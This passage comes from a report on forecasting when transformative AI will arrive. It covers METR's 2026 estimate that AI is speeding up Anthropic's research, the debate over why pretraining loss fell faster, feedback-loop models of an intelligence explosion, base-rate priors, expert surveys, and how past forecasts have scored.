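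The evidence for a present uplift of 2 is thin. A METR trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR says the true figure was probably higher, because some developers stayed out of the trial or held back work they expected AI to speed up. In an April survey, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4, but an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

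The Anthropic surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower. The table compares the effects of the two doubling times when the required uplift stays at 20.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Arrival, doubling every 5 months | Arrival, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 | April 2029 |
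| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | August 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | June 2027 |

The required uplift matters much less. The full model's median requirement is 32 rather than 20, which adds only three and a half months at the slower rate. By comparison, raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time. Coding uplift gives a firmer threshold, but its current level is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

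The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the group expected to keep rising by 15 points a year. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so the group assumed slower growth of five- to sevenfold a year. The group then had to guess how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

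### What the agreement of the three methods shows

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The agreement mainly shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with one another. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about two years will tend to guess values for time horizon, uplift and revenue that fit, even without doing the calculation. On the evidence he cited, Kokotajlo could have chosen a present uplift of 1.2, which would have moved the date in the simple uplift model 12 months later, or 4, which would have moved it eight months earlier.

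The three methods differ in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, but they share most of the model, including the projections of compute and staff and the account of how research improves software. An error in those shared parts could make all three dates wrong.

Agreement would be better evidence if different people had each set the parameters for a different method without discussing them. The three authors' overall medians were quite far apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, more than 40 years after Kokotajlo's.

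### How the authors grade AI 2027

The authors have also been comparing *AI 2027* with events. In April 2026 they estimated that the world was moving about 65 percent as fast as the scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70 to 90 percent in August, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

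The AI 2027 team thought the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate. They were less satisfied with the section on mid-2026, which predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together, as there was no sign that it had. Their largest error was about how important AI would seem to the public. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario, which made real progress on that measure look especially slow.

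Writing down a detailed scenario and checking it later is a better test than most AI forecasts get. But the authors are grading their own work, and their single figure for speed combines very different things, such as benchmark scores, data centres and revenue. Kokotajlo used the 75 percent figure to move his median one month earlier, treating it as a fourth method that agreed with the other three. It has the same problem as the other three, since he helped write and grade the scenario.

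### The November 2026 revision

Three months later, new METR estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already making overall AI progress 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. On this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

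All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They defined this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's previous median estimate was about the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

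The update kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Their median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the median later, because the speedup then started from a higher level and grew more slowly to reach 1.7-fold. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

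Filtering the simulations this way is sound if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were uncertain. But the model gave such a low probability to what happened that its structure may be wrong. In that case, the surviving simulations are a poor guide, because they matched events only by happening to combine several unlikely settings. The authors considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusions.

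The error was in the part of the model that had changed most in December 2025, when the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. The group had good reasons to lower the original estimate, which came partly from a bug and ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But if the 1.7-fold estimate is right, the group lowered its own too far.

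Since August, the forecasters have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Their forecasts can therefore support a premise about feasibility, like Carlsmith's. Supporting a premise that such AI will exist by a given date also requires estimating the chance that governments or companies slow its development. The forecasters called for a pause in November.

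## The acceleration reported in 2026

Since 2024 several measures of AI progress have risen faster than before, and in November 2026 METR and OpenAI published evidence of a further acceleration. A forecast that extends the earlier trend could therefore predict dates that are too late, though forecasters usually worry that a trend will flatten. If the acceleration is real, forecasters still have to judge its cause, because a one-time improvement and a lasting one imply different dates.

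### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first came out in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of models. Extending the slower trend gives a score of about 144 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That trend would not have reached 162 until 2029.

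Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so it remains unclear how fast future progress will be.

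The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no break in its trend. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted these conditions with reinforcement learning. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

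The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

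On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

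The result also depends on where the new trend starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of scores that Anthropic had published in the spring, reports that growth rose 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure depended almost entirely on a jump of about eight points in two months, from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

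Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models in METR's data rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Public models alone would leave that possibility open. However, a jump and a faster trend can both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview and found that growth afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and doubled only recently.

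METR was much less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about its pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's November dates are based on that figure.

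Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also cover one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, which the report describes only as a factor other than AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

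### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct answer, and then averages over all n tokens:

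loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

This number is also known as log-perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 17 percent a year.

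If compute grows at a steady rate, scaling laws would predict a slowdown, with loss falling slightly less each year. So OpenAI must have found better methods or data, increased its compute much faster, or changed something that affects the measurement. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI's progress looks very different when measured by loss than when measured by the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the ECI score kept rising at about its previous rate.

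Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

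Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the mismatch with the ECI arises partly because companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so the figure leaves out whatever that stage adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

That explains how scores could rise while loss stayed flat, but not why scores didn't start rising faster when loss began to fall quickly. Three METR researchers suggested an answer the next day, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ not only in how well they predict text but also in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that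 OpenAI's models have relied on these two abilities to different degrees over time. The ECI lets models write as much as they need, so it rewards both abilities.

If this is right, OpenAI's models got much better at using long answers until late 2025, and have since gained more from better prediction. For the ECI to stay on a straight line, the gains from longer answers must have slowed just as the gains from prediction picked up. That would be a convenient coincidence, and the researchers offer it only as a possibility.

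### AI speeding up AI research

The explanation that most affects timelines is that AI now does enough of the research to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI help this would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

If AI doubles overall progress while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If s is the share of past growth that came from efficiency, then

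required speedup in efficiency = 1 + 1 ÷ s

This is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in improving efficiency, so that

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, making research two to three times as productive takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that the labour speedup must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

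The match is less reassuring because METR's earlier work found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Other estimates were far lower. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that coding agents were probably speeding up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of more than 2, based on an eightfold rise in the code the researchers merged per day. With a labour speedup of 2.5, Cotra's formulas give overall progress that is only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster, near the bottom of METR's range. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that engineers working 1.6 times faster would speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is just one part of the work.

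AI may also have helped with pretraining. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data came from trying things and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do. But AI is a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's break, because a large training run takes three or four months. The models of February and March 2026 therefore depended mostly on research from 2025, when METR thinks other causes were important. AI is a better explanation for the later part of the fall.

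If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, the trend should steepen again, because better models will do more of the research on their successors. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Catching up at OpenAI

A simpler explanation of the loss data is that OpenAI fixed a problem with its pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements all at once and use computing capacity it had not been able to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for another large run. gw does not claim to be certain of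 this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

Catching up should end once the backlog is used up, so the average rate over the whole period, including the stall and the recovery, is a better guide than the rate since February. In METR's fit, loss fell by about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, or 0.047 a year. Another fall of that size would take until early 2028 at the recent rate and until late 2030 at the average rate.

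Anthropic's curve partly supports gw's catch-up explanation. Anthropic had no comparable stall to recover from, and its loss trend did accelerate less. But if Anthropic's acceleration is real, it must have a cause other than recovery from a stall.

### Reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist comments on METR's assessment and proposes a different one-time change to explain Anthropic's benchmark scores. The comment argues that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI, which pulled ahead after introducing reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore had a single speedup of about twofold, and Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough.

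Epoch AI's scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by 20 points in the 19 months to September 2025 and then by nearly 16 points in just over eight months. OpenAI's best score rose by 13 points in the eleven months after its first reasoning model, and by 12 in the next eleven. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's best score should have started rising faster a second time, but by July 2026 it had not. OpenAI may have benefited from AI assistance later than Anthropic did, or the benefits may not yet have reached its released models.

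The account does not explain why loss fell faster at both companies, since reinforcement learning comes after the stage that loss measures. It also conflicts with METR's judgement that AI is the main reason for Anthropic's current pace, though METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted.

nostalgebraist's explanation predicts that Anthropic will continue along its new, steeper line without another bend, and the line could flatten if reinforcement learning runs out of room. dprkay suspects that it already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be impossible to double again.

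### Changes in what the measures capture

Part of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact. A model could also get better at predicting code because its developer added more code to the training data, without improving as much at other tasks.

In 2024, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the loss data do not correct for this. The newer tokens are longer on average, which makes each one harder to predict. If the data are uncorrected, they understate progress before 2026, so the earlier rate is too low and the true acceleration is less than sevenfold.

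Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks, so dprkay wonders whether this tends to produce straight lines regardless of the underlying progress. An index built from such benchmarks could miss a real acceleration, or show one that exists only on checkable tasks. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons, reported in Kinniment and colleagues, is also based on checkable tasks.

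If the measures are at fault, the apparent acceleration should shrink when researchers use new code, different text or tasks that need human judgement.

### Different dates from the same data

To see how much the choice of explanation matters, suppose that in November 2026 a milestone was still six years away at the pace of progress before October 2025. The table shows when it would arrive under one simple version of each explanation, with the pace before October 2025 set to 1.

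| Explanation | Pace from November 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more and more | 2, doubling every year | Mid-2028 |
| AI gives a constant speedup | 2 | November 2029 |
| The benchmarks exaggerate the change | 1.4 | Early 2031 |
| Reinforcement learning gives one more fast year | 2 for a year, then 1 | November 2031 |
| The companies have finished catching up | 1 | November 2032 |

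All five rows are compatible with a year of progress at roughly twice the old measured pace, but their dates span more than four years. METR's uncertainty also shifts the date considerably. A constant pace of 3 gives November 2028, and 1.3 gives mid-2031.

The explanations can also each be partly true. OpenAI may have been catching up in pretraining while Anthropic was expanding reinforcement learning, with AI helping both. In that case, a forecaster would need to know how much each factor contributed, and the published data don't include that.

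If the loss of OpenAI's next few models falls at about 0.05 a year, gw's explanation will look much more plausible, and if it keeps falling at 0.156 a year, a backlog of old ideas will be hard to believe. OpenAI's benchmark scores are a good test of nostalgebraist's idea, because the company has used reinforcement learning at scale since 2024. A second bend in those scores could not be due to a late start, and would point to AI assistance or some other new cause.

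Plotting loss against training compute, as Raschka wants, would show how much of the improvement came from better methods, but not whether people or AI found those methods. To find that out, researchers need records of how much work AI did on each improvement, or trials in which some teams work without AI. Anthropic's redacted evidence may already contain some of this information.

The price of compute offers a rougher check from outside the companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Mythos Preview came out, Benjamin Todd noted that this price might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Rising customer demand could also push the price up, so an increase would be weak evidence that research is accelerating.

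### Earlier automation and a runaway feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence, a scenario often called an intelligence explosion.

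A runaway acceleration requires a feedback loop that is strong enough even without more compute. Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, through all three steps, to a further improvement r times as large. When r is less than 1,

total improvement = first improvement ÷ (1 − r)

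If r is 0.5, the improvements add up to twice the first one and then stop. If r is 1 or more, they continue indefinitely.

Davidson now thinks better AI adds much more labour than he previously thought. His views on the other steps have changed less. A twofold speedup without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still become serious later, and some algorithmic improvements may appear only as training runs get larger. METR foresaw no bottleneck, and Davidson counts this as evidence against these limits, but readers can't see the analysis behind METR's view.

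The acceleration still affects his view somewhat, even if AI contributed little to it. If reinforcement learning caused it, ordinary research effort produced more progress than he had expected, so the last step of the loop is stronger than he thought. He is still unsure whether a runaway acceleration would happen, and is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

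The measured pace at Anthropic can support a timelines premise about automated AI research, with some allowance for how narrow the tasks are. A premise that superintelligence will follow soon afterwards also requires a value for r. A single year at a faster pace is not enough to estimate r, because a constant speedup and the early part of a runaway acceleration look much the same.

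## Forecasts from base rates and surveys, and how forecasts have scored

The forecasts described so far extend a measured trend in AI or in the resources that go into it. A forecaster can instead start from how long researchers have been trying to build general AI, or ask experts when they expect it. The dates of many short-term forecasts have now passed, so the accuracy of expert judgement can be compared with that of plain extrapolation.

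### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they knew little about AI except when research on it began and that it had not yet succeeded. The milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no higher cost. Carlsmith consulted Davidson's report for his 65 percent estimate.

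The simplest version, which Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is evidence that this chance is low. The standard way to estimate it is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes.

Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, each counted as a failure. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1.5 percent chance of arriving in the next year and a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson identifies severe problems with this calculation. For example, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research, before there were any failures to count.

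He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f. In the simplest case,

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

chance of AGI within m years = m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. If f is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is

16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15) ≈ 4.2 percent

Davidson's full model has another input, the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. These formulas set it to 1.

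Davidson chose f, the first-trial probability, using common sense and how often comparable efforts had succeeded. Setting f to 1/300 implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 14 percent chance within 50 years and 25 percent within 100. A forecaster who finds that too low can raise f. Davidson sometimes used his own view of a reasonable final probability to constrain the inputs, and in those cases the results partly reflect that view.

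The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began. The count could start in 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, or in 2012, when deep learning began to advance rapidly. The table gives the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 for each choice.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1837 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 8% | 20% | 64% |
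| 1/100 | 5.4% | 8.9% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

When the first-trial probability is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who didn't expect quick success learns little from a few decades of failure. The result then depends almost entirely on f, the input with the least data behind it.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting calendar years gives 1966, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also tried counting the work of researchers and the growth of compute, so that a year with faster growth contains more trials. Suppose that each year from 2020 to 2036 counts as four earlier years because compute grows that much faster. With f still at 1/300 for an early year, there are 64 trials ahead instead of 16, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 15 percent. After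 considering several definitions, Davidson's central estimate was about 8 percent, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

This method extrapolates from a real record, but one in which every year counts as the same failure. In 2020, the calendar version with f at 1/300 gave AGI a 12 percent chance by 2070. At the end of 2026 it gives 11 percent, because it counts the past six years only as six more failures and ignores everything AI learned to do in that time. The method is therefore useful mainly as a starting point, and a forecaster has to decide how far the measured trends should move the estimate.

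### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. More than 1,000 researchers answered the latest, in December 2024. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

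AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a larger round, with 2,778 researchers, that shows how much the wording of a question matters. One group estimated when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

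Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the survey answers into a forecast with a 10 percent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The forecast for automating all occupations did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

The two answers conflict, as they did in the older survey that Carlsmith cited. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later. People may picture separate, well-defined pieces of work when they read "tasks" and a whole career, such as a surgeon's, when they read "occupations". The answers about tasks put the probability by Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 above 50 percent, while the answers about occupations put it below 50 percent.

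AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. In earlier rounds, the second group's answers tended to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For the task question, the fixed years went only 40 years ahead, so the second group's probabilities after 2063 come entirely from the fitted curves.

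AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines these choices. It recommends pooling answers to the task and occupation questions and showing how widely individual answers vary, since the average curve hides most of the disagreement. Pooling is sensible if the two questions are about the same event, but it averages inconsistent answers without explaining why they differ.

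The dates also move quickly. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, and little more than a year later those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That would make the dates too early, the opposite of the error in the forecast about mathematics.

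A newer source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. By the time of the survey, METR had published the faster time-horizon trend, and that same spring Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder by mid-2028. The milestones differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

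*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Staff see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

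### Who was furthest off

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that things the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's forecasts as a member of LEAP were higher than most, but some were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel, but AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

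Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest company in September, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion. Overall, though, its authors judge that events have moved more slowly than the scenario predicted.

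Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Todd scored the forecasts before the end of 2026, which makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for December is clearly too low as soon as AI passes it, while one that looks too high could still prove right until the year ends. For example, Todd thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. This bias can't explain a miss as large as 94 percent against 32, but it does make "almost everyone underestimated" seem slightly broader than the evidence so far supports.

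Forecasters did much better on benchmark questions for 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers to a survey with the scores at the end of the year. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were also about right on METR's RE-Bench, but they were too low by 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and by 20 points on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The record of expert judgement depends a good deal on which experts are surveyed, since most of the LEAP panel later expected a lower FrontierMath score for 2026 than this survey's median for 2025.

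### Extrapolation against judgement

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If they rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, a model that has gone from 2 to 4 percent should be expected to reach 8 percent next, but he had expected a score of 10 percent to rise to about 12.

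Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. She forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March, she considered this forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

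The table compares these forecasts with two simple extrapolations. One uses METR's original doubling time of seven months, and the other uses the 4.3 months that METR estimated in January 2026. For the 50 percent horizon, both start from five hours in November 2025. For the 80 percent horizon, both start from GPT-5 in August 2025, on the assumption that its 80 percent horizon was a fifth of its 50 percent horizon.

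| Forecast for the end of 2026 | People's forecasts | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent time horizon | 24 hours (Cotra) | 18 hours | 41 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most of LEAP), 6 hours (Todd) | 2.5 hours | 7 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |

Extending the recent trend beat Cotra's median by a factor of about 1.7, though her median was still better than what the long-run trend would have given. She adjusted in the right direction, but by too little. The successful extrapolation also depended on a judgement that two years of fast growth were a better guide than six years of slower growth.

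The results are rough. METR's 40-hour figure comes from a newer set of tasks, so it can't be used to tell whether Cotra's 80th percentile was too low or her March guess of 100 hours was too high. The 80 percent horizon is even less certain. Todd thinks his 6-hour forecast is on track, but Naam's estimate for September, converted from benchmark scores, was already 26.7 hours.

FrontierMath scores are harder to extrapolate. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2 percent before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December and 24 percent afterwards. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 measured the past year's progress in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and expected the same gain again. The forecast for the end of 2026 would be 60 percent if the past year's gain were measured from 24 percent, and 96 percent if it were measured from 2 percent. Both are much closer to the actual 94 percent than Todd's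 32, although he made his forecast without the final 2025 score. But the difference between 60 and 96 comes from one announcement, and a forecaster couldn't tell from the scores alone which starting point to use.

Some questions had no useful trend to extrapolate. AI had solved no Millennium Prize problems before 2026, so a trend line would have predicted that it would continue to solve none. Todd had given a 7 percent chance to AI solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries. Extrapolating FrontierMath scores would have helped only a forecaster who already believed the gap was small.

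Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds that they were right. A forecaster who assumed that economic effects would rise in step with benchmark scores would have greatly overestimated them.

Simple extrapolation therefore has a good recent record on time horizons and benchmark scores, provided the forecaster used data from after 2024. Its advantage is probably smaller in calmer periods, when expert forecasts are close to the trend line. In the 2025 survey, for example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right.

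### From benchmark forecasts to transformative AI

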